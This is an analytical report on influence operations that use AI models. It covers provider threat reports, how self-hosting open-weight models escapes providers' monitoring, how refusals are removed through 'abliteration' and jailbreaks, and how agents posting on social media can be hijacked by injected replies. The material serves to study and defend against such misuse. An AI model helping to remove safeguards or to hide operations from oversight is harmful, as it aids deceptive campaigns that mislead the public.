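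These users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Anthropic then checked the users against public sources. It doesn't connect the accounts with the Iranian network that posed as Americans on Instagram. But the accounts do show Iranian state institutions using a closed American model at roughly the same time that another Iranian campaign, according to US officials, used a Chinese one.

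OpenAI found users in China who had made a similar mistake. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a network it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for short comments and comic strips, mostly in English, about data centers driving up Americans' electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted these on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI believes the operators worked at a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients.

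They also asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports, which explained how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activities so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination. OpenAI could therefore read the plan directly, while Facebook would have had to infer it from the accounts' behavior. They also asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", which the model refused to write.

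Few people seem to have noticed the campaign. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the argument over data centers "existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

### Seeing an operation before it is posted

Anthropic argues that model providers are better placed than social media platforms to catch influence operations early. A platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. Operators use the provider's model to plan the campaign and write the material, so the provider may be able to stop them before anything is public.

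The best example in Anthropic's report is in its chapter on surveillance. In June 2026 the company banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf for what appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor called S2T. The account had also generated more than 255 fake social media identities, apparently for later use. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the identities.

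The nine influence operations are less convincing evidence on this point, because all of them had already got some material to the public. Russian state media had broadcast text from Claude, and the French network had published thousands of articles. Anthropic says it disrupted that network early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites were publishing in coordination by 11 September 2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network published for at least eleven weeks before it was disrupted. "Early" must therefore mean before the sites had many readers, which still matters but is a weaker claim than stopping an operation before its first post. The report may also under-represent operations that ended at the planning stage, since they leave less to write about.

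Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation goes live. From then on, it depends on public sources and data from other companies, as any outside researcher would.

A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its model, which can be small. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that also appears in Meta's August report. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The articles on the site didn't come from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. Its investigators started with a few AI-generated posts, which led them to the website, its "sovereignty index" and a group of Telegram channels. If the operators had written those posts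 themselves, OpenAI would have had nothing to start from.

### What monitoring misses

Two of Anthropic's nine cases started with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence in Africa, pointed the company to the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. A tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan operation. Anthropic credits the other seven cases to its own detections and investigations.

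These reports cover only people who were caught, and several of them were careless. An Iranian official who doesn't tell the chatbot who employs him, or a contractor who edits his work reports himself, is harder to identify and less likely to appear in the reports. Users can also hide behind more than a VPN. Anthropic lists third-party services that hide a customer's address, and in one of its criminal cases an attacker used an AI API key stolen from a victim for about three weeks. A provider that checks which customer a stolen key belongs to finds a legitimate business.

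The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common such operations are or which countries run most of them. Neither company has published a count of the operations it misses, and it's hard to see how it could. Nine cases in about nine months might be nearly all of the influence operations on Claude or a small fraction of them.

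AI companies also have their own interests. OpenAI needs data centers, and its June report is about foreigners stirring up opposition to them. The second network in that report, "Tech and Tariffs", had links to X accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledges that the American debate over data centers is legitimate and that the campaigns had little effect. But outsiders can't check its private records to see whether it would have reported a campaign praising data centers as quickly.

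WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts have called on governments to regulate AI instead of relying on companies to police themselves. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make value judgments for a whole society without democratic oversight. In influence operations, a private company decides which political speech is deceptive enough to justify closing a customer's account. This is fairly easy to decide when the customer is creating a thousand fake voters, but much harder when the customer is a public relations agency that won't name its client.

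Banned operators can also come back. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detections to catch them. The Kenyan case came to light because OpenAI was tracking people who had returned to its service after a ban. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic, which then found an operation on Claude. When both companies monitor their models and talk to each other, switching between them may not help an operator much. Self-hosting a downloaded model, however, removes the provider from nearly all of these steps.

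## What does running the model yourself hide, and from whom?

Self-hosting hides an operator's requests from AI companies, but social media platforms can still see the finished posts. How much stays hidden depends on where the model runs, and an operator with an open-weight model has four main choices.

### Four places to run the same model

The easiest way to use one of these models is through the developer's own API, where DeepSeek, for example, can read the text and close the account. But DeepSeek may not look for influence operations, and it isn't known to publish reports on them like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A Chinese state agency also may not mind if a Chinese company can read its requests.

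Other companies can also run published weights and sell access to them. The host can then read the customer's text and block the customer, while the model's developer normally sees none of it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 queried a language model through the API of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* lists an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, among the models this malware used. A ban by one host does little, though, because another host can offer the same weights and the operator's prompts will work there unchanged.

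An operator can instead rent a computer from a cloud company and run the weights on it. The companies that would normally read the text then don't receive it. The cloud company could copy the disk if a court ordered it to, but it doesn't routinely read what passes between a customer's programs. It can end the rental at any time.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies stole computer time by installing an open-weight model in cloud accounts they had already broken into. The cloud company's records would show the victim as the customer. The hackers avoided some of the monitoring on commercial AI services, and detection depended more on the victim's own security controls.

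If the operator owns the hardware, no rental company is involved either. A shop may know that it sold someone a few graphics cards. The police could seize the machines if they knew their location, but are unlikely to when the operator works for the same government.

| Where the model runs | Who can normally read the requests | Who can cut off access | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
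| Third-party hosting service | The host | The host | The host, but usually not the developer |
| Rented cloud hardware | Only the operator | The cloud company | The cloud company, unless the account is stolen or in a false name |
| Owned hardware | Only the operator | Nobody remotely | Perhaps the seller of the hardware |

An open-weight model escapes monitoring only if the operator runs it on hardware they rent or own. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told The New York Times that no company can shut down open models running on private hardware (reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). This is true of hardware the operator owns, but a cloud company can still switch off a rented machine if it has a reason to investigate that customer.

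A campaign of this kind needs so little computing power that its size alone wouldn't make it stand out among a cloud company's customers. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each post 10 comments a day, and each comment takes an agent 5 steps. That makes 50,000 requests a day. If the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 100 at each step, it processes 205 million tokens a day, or about 2,400 a second. A model like Qwen4-35B-A3B uses 3 billion of its weights for each token and needs roughly two calculations per weight used, so the total is about 14 trillion calculations a second. A good gaming card can do more than 100 trillion under ideal conditions. Real programs run much slower than that, and a larger model would need more computing power, but an operation the size of IntelEye's could plausibly run on a machine or two.

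Self-hosting also has ordinary uses that depend on the same privacy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model while dealing with an autonomous cyberattack in July because the safeguards of American models obstructed its defence. According to the company's account, reposted by the forum user yesman, commercial APIs had blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, so the attackers' data and the passwords and keys in it never left its systems. An influence operation can keep its instructions private in the same way.

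### Why a release cannot be undone

DeepSeek can't withdraw the V4 models it released in April the way a company can switch off a closed model. *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them permanently. If DeepSeek deleted its download page, new users would have to look elsewhere, but existing copies would still run and their owners could share them. People also publish compressed and altered versions of popular models under new names, so a hosting site that wanted to remove a model would have to find those too.

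Operators who run a model themselves can also skip updates. When a provider learns of a trick that gets past its model's refusals, it can fix the model on its servers, and customers get the new version automatically. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people switch, and an operator whose copy already writes whatever they ask has no reason to. An old copy lacks information about events after its training, but this matters little for an agent that replies to posts, because it gets that information from the posts and news articles it reads.

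Licences offer little control over how these models are used. The MIT License that covers DeepSeek's V4 requires only that anyone who passes on a copy include the copyright notice and the licence text. An influence operation that runs on V4 breaks the rules of Facebook and X, and perhaps election law, but it doesn't break DeepSeek's licence. The December 2024 licence for DeepSeek's original V3 model did ban several uses, including spreading verifiably false information to harm others, but DeepSeek moved to the MIT License the following year.

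Alibaba's licence terms vary between Qwen models. It released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache License 2.0, but wrote separate licences for the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions. Users therefore have to check the licence of the exact model.

A developer can enforce even a strict licence only against people it can find and sue, and only if it is willing to go to court. Such a licence might worry IntelEye, a company with an office in Tel Aviv and publicly named founders, but an anonymous operator or an Iranian state institution has little to fear from it.

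### How durable are the safeguards?

The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and whoever holds the weights can remove it. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judges the guardrails of open-weight models to be "ineffective and easy-to-remove". Research also suggests that they are.

Several teams have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined some of these defences and found that small changes in how they ran the tests could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. They concluded that durability is very hard even to measure, and that published results can easily give a false sense of security.

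A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than earlier defences did. But they could still use that information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

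Filtering a model's training data probably won't help against influence operations, because writing a fake comment about immigration takes the same skill as writing a real one. A developer can leave out technical papers on pathogens without much loss to ordinary users, but a model needs political arguments, casual English and social media comments for harmless work.

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, operators had in most cases removed the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. Al Bayan's wording, "a number of cases", is weaker. If the "cases" are the four campaigns, "most" means at least three. IntelEye's could be the exception, since its co-founder's statement hints at an unmodified model.

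The officials said the operators had "turned off" the safeguards, which could mean that they altered the weights, downloaded a copy that someone else had altered, or ran the model without the developer's filters. Refusals trained into a model can't be switched off the way a server's filter can. None of these would prove that the operators hosted the model themselves, because a third-party host can also offer an altered model.

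The officials haven't explained how they know. A researcher reading the finished posts might notice a text that a model would normally refuse to write, but couldn't tell why the model hadn't refused. The officials would need access to the operators' machines or messages, or a source inside the operation, to be certain. Operators also don't always need to remove safeguards, as the Kenyan operator's routine-looking requests to Claude showed.

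### What stays visible from outside

Fake accounts have to appear in public to be useful. Wherever the model runs, a platform can see when each account was created, which IP addresses and devices it connects from, whom it follows and when it posts. Social media companies and US intelligence became aware of IntelEye's campaign earlier in 2026, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*.

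Outside researchers see less than the platform does, but they can find many fake accounts from public data. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* used machine learning to identify fake accounts on X that promote Russia or China. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that an average of 86% of the accounts the method flagged were fake (its precision) and that it caught 83% of the fake accounts (its recall). Precision depends on how many fakes are in the sample, so the same method would produce a larger share of false alarms on a platform where nearly every account is genuine.

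The accounts are also getting better at hiding. VPNCentral reports that more of them now post slowly and go quiet for long stretches of the day, like a person who sleeps and works. Two Six Technologies identified some of their images as AI-generated but found other uses of AI harder to spot. Methods like these identify the accounts and their political purpose but reveal little about the software behind them.

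An operation also depends on other businesses, from which it may buy phone numbers to verify accounts, proxy connections that make the accounts appear to be in Chicago, or the accounts themselves, as IntelEye did. Each purchase leaves a payment record and makes the operation a customer of the supplier. These traces can lead to the operator even if the model runs on the operator's own computer. The hosting company that supplies a proxy can see that a machine abroad is connecting to Instagram through it, though encryption hides the content.

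Large operations also produce documents, such as budgets and sales brochures, that sometimes become public. A research team at Vanderbilt University spent months studying the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with ties to the Chinese state, according to The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026). Internal documents can describe plans, customers and software that nobody could reconstruct from the posts. They can also be exaggerated, particularly if they were written to win a contract.

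### Working out which model an operator used

Finding a fake account is much easier than naming the model that wrote its posts. Models' outputs do differ in recognisable ways. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell the outputs of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart, and it was right about 97% of the time. But it only had to choose among those five, while an investigator has to consider hundreds of models, including altered copies, and may have only comments of a dozen words to work with.

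Some developers train their models on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this to their models. A distilled model may pick up the rival's style, so an account's writing may not reveal which model it runs on. Asking the account isn't reliable either, since early versions of DeepSeek V3 sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT.

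Investigators have therefore relied on other evidence, and their confidence has varied with it. The APT28 malware is among the clearest cases, because a program that requests a model from a hosting service has to name it, and anyone who takes the program apart can read the name. Joyce, in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, calls attackers' use of this kind of malware experimental, but there is little doubt about which model it used.

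An account that OpenAI banned provides weaker evidence, but about a case much closer to the newspaper's story. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so it had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

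The reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in the user's province alone. They mentioned locally deployed AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and content writing. One said teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. If this is true, Chinese police units were running Chinese open-weight models themselves for influence operations almost a year before the newspaper's story.

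OpenAI says it can't confirm which models the operators used. It could confirm other parts of the story because the status report named hashtags. Investigators searched for one that translates as "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. The posts didn't appear to come from OpenAI's own models, but that doesn't identify the model the operators did use. The user wrote only that the teams had "experimented" with DeepSeek and Qwen, and they might have used them for monitoring or translation rather than to write posts.

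Operators who self-host a model for one task may still use a closed model for another. The closed model's provider can then learn about their work on a model it doesn't run, but only if they mention it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and also asked it about further automation with DeepSeek.

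Google said less about the model in its cloud case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 8 September. SiliconANGLE describes the use of open-weight models in hacked clouds as "suspected activity" by UNC6508, Google's label for the espionage group, while Gizmodo presents it as something Google observed the group doing. SiliconANGLE's more careful wording is preferable because Ticong also says that Google only suspects this group. None of the three accounts names the model. Google may know which model it was, since the files could still have been on the victims' machines, but the hackers may have deleted them.

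Google had also been looking for AI-run influence campaigns, but Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the company hadn't observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live campaign. The New York Times published its story ten days later. Google may not have seen these campaigns, since Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok belong to other companies. Or it may have seen them but not considered them successful, which would fit the officials' description of them as crude.

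Officials haven't disclosed why they believe the Iranian and Chinese campaigns used Chinese models. They could have found a model's name in the operators' software, read the operators' messages or received records from a hosting company. Any of these would be good evidence. They could also have inferred it from the style of the posts, which would be much weaker evidence. The OpenAI case makes it more plausible that a Chinese state operation would run DeepSeek or Qwen locally, but no public evidence connects that police user with the campaign the newspaper reported.

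## Why would operators choose Chinese open-weight models?

Only one of the four operators has publicly explained its choice of model, and that explanation is also its defence. According to The Jerusalem Post, Maor Sellek of IntelEye said the company worked with DeepSeek to understand how people could misuse "models with insufficient safeguards". The people behind the other three campaigns have said nothing, and no leaked plan or message shows them comparing models, so any other motive is, for now, an inference from what the models offer.

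Operators may have different reasons for choosing open-weight models and for choosing Chinese ones. An operator who wants a model that nobody else can switch off needs open weights. But an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would meet that need just as well, so it doesn't explain why an operator would choose a Chinese one.

### No company to shut it down

Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told The New York Times that open models allow a new level of autonomy because they can run on private hardware, where no company can intervene (*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*). By "autonomy" he seems to mean the operator's independence from a provider. Moving a model to a private computer doesn't make an agent better at acting alone, and Anthropic has found an agent running an influence operation on Claude without a person directing each session.

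Losing access to a model would disrupt an agent-run campaign more than one staffed by people. If 1,000 fake accounts get all their text through one API account, a ban cuts off all of them, whereas people who lose access to ChatGPT can still write their own posts. But operators often recover from bans by opening new accounts or switching to another provider. They may worry more about exposure, since a provider that catches an operation can publish the instructions the operators gave the model.

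Chan's argument applies only to operators who host the model themselves, and nobody has said publicly where any of the four campaigns ran its model. The second Israeli company may have used a model hosted by a provider, if it was behind the Israeli network that Meta removed.

### Access from Iran and China

OpenAI bars users in China and Anthropic bars users in Iran, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Iran has also long wanted to depend less on foreign technology. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, traces Iran's national AI strategy to a 2021 directive from Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader. Sanctions and isolation have since held back the country's own AI development. A Chinese model is still foreign, but once Iranian users have downloaded it, they can run it without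 needing a foreign company's permission or a way to pay it.

The American restrictions are easy to evade, however. The Iranian institutions used VPNs to reach Claude. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the Chinese network that posted about data centers also used them to reach ChatGPT. An influence operation usually needs such tools anyway, because an account posing as a student in San Diego looks suspicious if it connects from Tehran.

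Running a model locally wouldn't keep the campaign going during Iran's 2026 internet blackouts. The model would still work without a foreign connection, but the agents need one to post on Instagram.

Israeli companies can buy American AI services, so access doesn't explain their choice. For a Chinese operator, a Chinese model is the local product. The closest precedent is GoLaxy, the Beijing firm with ties to the Chinese state. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal company documents describing a system for profiling people from their social media and producing messages to influence them. According to the documents, GoLaxy used DeepSeek. The company denied building a bot network or working on elections.

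If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, was building AI propaganda tools on an open-weight Chinese model more than a year before the newspaper's story. The documents may exaggerate what the system could do, but GoLaxy had little reason to invent its use of DeepSeek. The case makes the officials' account of the Chinese campaign more plausible. But no public evidence connects GoLaxy with that campaign, and its choice of model doesn't explain why an Iranian or Israeli operator would make the same choice.

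### The best open-weight models are Chinese

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score. In June 2026, near the end of the Iranian campaign, its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 51. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 44, and Kimi K2.6 scored 43. Chinese companies made all four models. GLM-5.2 had just come out, so anyone who set up agents earlier in the year had to use a weaker model.

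On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, so the new scores aren't comparable with those from June. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Developer | Weights in late October | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
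| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 |

On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best downloadable models were 26 points behind the leader and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as open, the gap was 12 points, up from 3 in the previous version. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, attributes the increase to the new version's private questions and its greater emphasis on agent tasks. Private questions are a better test because models can learn the answers to public ones during training.

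The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated it was about eight months behind the leading models. On a public coding benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

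CAISI's estimate uses a method from school testing. It assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and models the probability of success as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

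Other estimates of the Chinese lag vary. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its 4-month figure from a Mozilla report. *Red Lines* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, estimates 3 to 12 months.

A gap of this size matters little for writing a two-sentence comment, but it matters more for running an agent, because errors accumulate over many steps. If opening a fake account takes 20 steps, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes all 20 about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them only about 36% of the time.

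An operator who only wanted the most capable model would therefore have chosen a closed American one. But capability helps explain why an operator who wanted open weights would choose Chinese ones. In a joint report dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that no American open-weight model can compete with Chinese ones on both price and performance. The committee wants the United States to build one that can, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but its finding is supported by the June ranking, in which none of the top four models was American or European.

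American open-weight models were still good enough for simple work, and at least one, gpt-oss, was popular. According to CAISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its November 2025 release as gpt-oss had a month after its own. The difference in quality probably wouldn't have ruled out gpt-oss for an operator who only needed short comments in English.

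### Do Chinese models refuse less?

CAISI's evaluations give some support to Sellek's complaint about insufficient safeguards, although they concentrate on hacking and biology rather than fake accounts. In the newest, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. But the testers had disabled the external safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the test doesn't establish that Kimi K3 refuses less often than the public versions of those models.

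CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier that month, makes this comparison. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without extra filters, as an operator hosting the model might. It used the American models through their developers' services, with the filters that ordinary customers get. Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models may therefore come from these filters rather than from their training.

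GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI explains the hacking results by saying that the safeguards don't fully work when a request isn't framed as overtly malicious. If the same is true of propaganda, the model would probably comply with a request to reply to a senator's post in the voice of a retired teacher.

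The best-known numbers come from NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself in this evaluation too, so the results don't depend on any filtering by DeepSeek's own service.

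One weakness CAISI found would be a drawback for an influence operation. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. An agent that comments on social media is constantly reading text from strangers. Someone who suspects that an agent runs an account could post a reply telling it to do something else, and an easily hijacked agent might obey.

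Chinese models also have their own restrictions. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That censorship probably wouldn't have hindered an Iranian campaign aimed at Americans.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece" and objects that there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. He has a point about the presentation, since NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But that doesn't make the jailbreak results wrong, and a model can have weak refusals without containing spyware. CAISI has since published findings that are more favourable to Chinese developers, including its judgment that GLM-5.2 is probably more resistant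 to hijacking than other open-weight models.

The strength of the original safeguards may not have mattered, since US officials say the operators turned them off in most of the cases. CAISI points out that people can remove refusals from open-weight models with methods such as "abliteration", which finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model that accompanies refusals. An operator willing to do this can do it to gpt-oss as well. Weak safeguards are most attractive to someone who wants to use a model without modifying it, as IntelEye may have done.

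### What would the tokens cost?

Price is a common reason for ordinary companies to use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee says cost, customization and near-frontier performance are driving their adoption in the United States. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, calls them a "cheaper, open alternative". *Red Lines* reports that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than similar American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. That figure is for the most extreme comparison, so an influence operation may save much less.

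Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts that each take 20 actions a day, and each action uses 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Its 20,000 daily actions would use 100 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. CAISI published the developers' prices for two models of similar ability in May 2026, when the Iranian accounts were active, and Artificial Analysis gave the price of GLM-5.2 in June. The last row is a hypothetical flagship model with an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

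| Model | Input per day | Output per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed, US) | 100 × $0.75 = $75.00 | 6 × $4.50 = $27.00 | $102.00 |
| GLM-5.2 (open, China) | 100 × $1.40 = $140.00 | 6 × $4.40 = $26.40 | $166.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open, China) | 100 × $1.74 = $174.00 | 6 × $3.48 = $20.88 | $194.88 |
| Flagship closed model (assumed price) | 100 × $5.00 = $500.00 | 6 × $25.00 = $150.00 | $650.00 |

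The cheapest of the four is a closed American model, but discounts for repeated text can change the order, and agents repeat a lot of text. DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million input tokens that its servers had recently processed, while OpenAI charged $0.075. If a fraction *c* of the input qualifies for the discount, a day on DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 194.88 − 172.55*c* dollars and a day on GPT-5.4 mini costs 102 − 67.50*c* dollars, so DeepSeek is cheaper when *c* is above about 0.88. An agent that sends the same long instructions before every short comment might reach this level, but one that reads a new article each time probably wouldn't.

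Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. When CAISI measured the total cost of completing benchmark tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average.

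Prices have changed since the spring. Franzen reports that the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.003 per million repeated input tokens at off-peak hours, so 100 million of them would cost 30 cents.

All of these are prices for hosted models. An operator who self-hosts pays for hardware and electricity, whether or not the agents are busy.

These sums are small for a government. At $194.88 a day, DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $71,000 a year. If the Iranian campaign was the network of 35 accounts that Meta removed, the same level of activity per account would have cost about $7 a day on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $23 on the hypothetical flagship. Price is therefore a poor explanation for the Iranian choice. It could matter more to a private company running a thousand accounts for profit, but such a company could also have saved money with GPT-5.4 mini.

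### Deniability

Anyone can download DeepSeek, so finding it in an operation doesn't identify the operator. Operators who host the model themselves also leave no customer record with an AI company. An Iranian or Israeli operator might hope that a Chinese model would lead investigators to suspect China.

Iran values deniability. Recorded Future describes the country's strategy as relying on cheap, scalable methods that it can deny using. The company expects AI agents to help Iranian hacking groups hide, because automation can obscure the habits investigators use to recognise a known group. It also expects generative AI to help conceal the state's role in influence operations by producing personas and supporting material.

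But these benefits come from using any AI, and a closed model can provide most of them. The added advantage of using a widely available model is smaller, because outsiders rarely find out which model wrote a post. Using one also didn't keep these campaigns secret for long. US officials say they traced all four to states or companies, and IntelEye has confirmed its involvement.

### Operators who kept using closed models

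Many state-backed operators were still using closed models in 2026, which suggests that open-weight models weren't clearly better for influence operations. Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to plan campaigns. On 8 October, three weeks after the newspaper's story, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", which used ChatGPT. Its operators planted articles under the names of invented journalists and also posted comments in bulk, which is close to what the agents on Chinese models were doing.

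Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" and a Russian operation 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, which was unprecedented in its reports. Security researchers called the campaigns that used Chinese models crude. ChatGPT may not explain the difference, since an article in a real news outlet has readers that a new fake account lacks. But the ban on Iranian users hadn't kept a serious Iranian operation off a closed American model.

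Recorded Future studied Iran's use of AI between January and June 2026, the same months the Iranian accounts were active. It concludes that AI made existing Iranian methods faster and larger in scale without changing the strategy, and helped most with information warfare. The tools it names in hacking and influence operations are mainly American. One Iranian hacking group used Google's Gemini to develop malware. Another, Ababil of Minab, reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases in an April attack on an American vehicle-tracking service. The parts of the study on hacking and influence operations don't mention a Chinese language model.

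However, this evidence is skewed toward American companies' models. Recorded Future draws on reports by Google and OpenAI, which can see misuse of their own models but not of a copy of DeepSeek run privately in Iran. Their reports would still be about Gemini and ChatGPT even if Iranian operators had moved half their work to private models.

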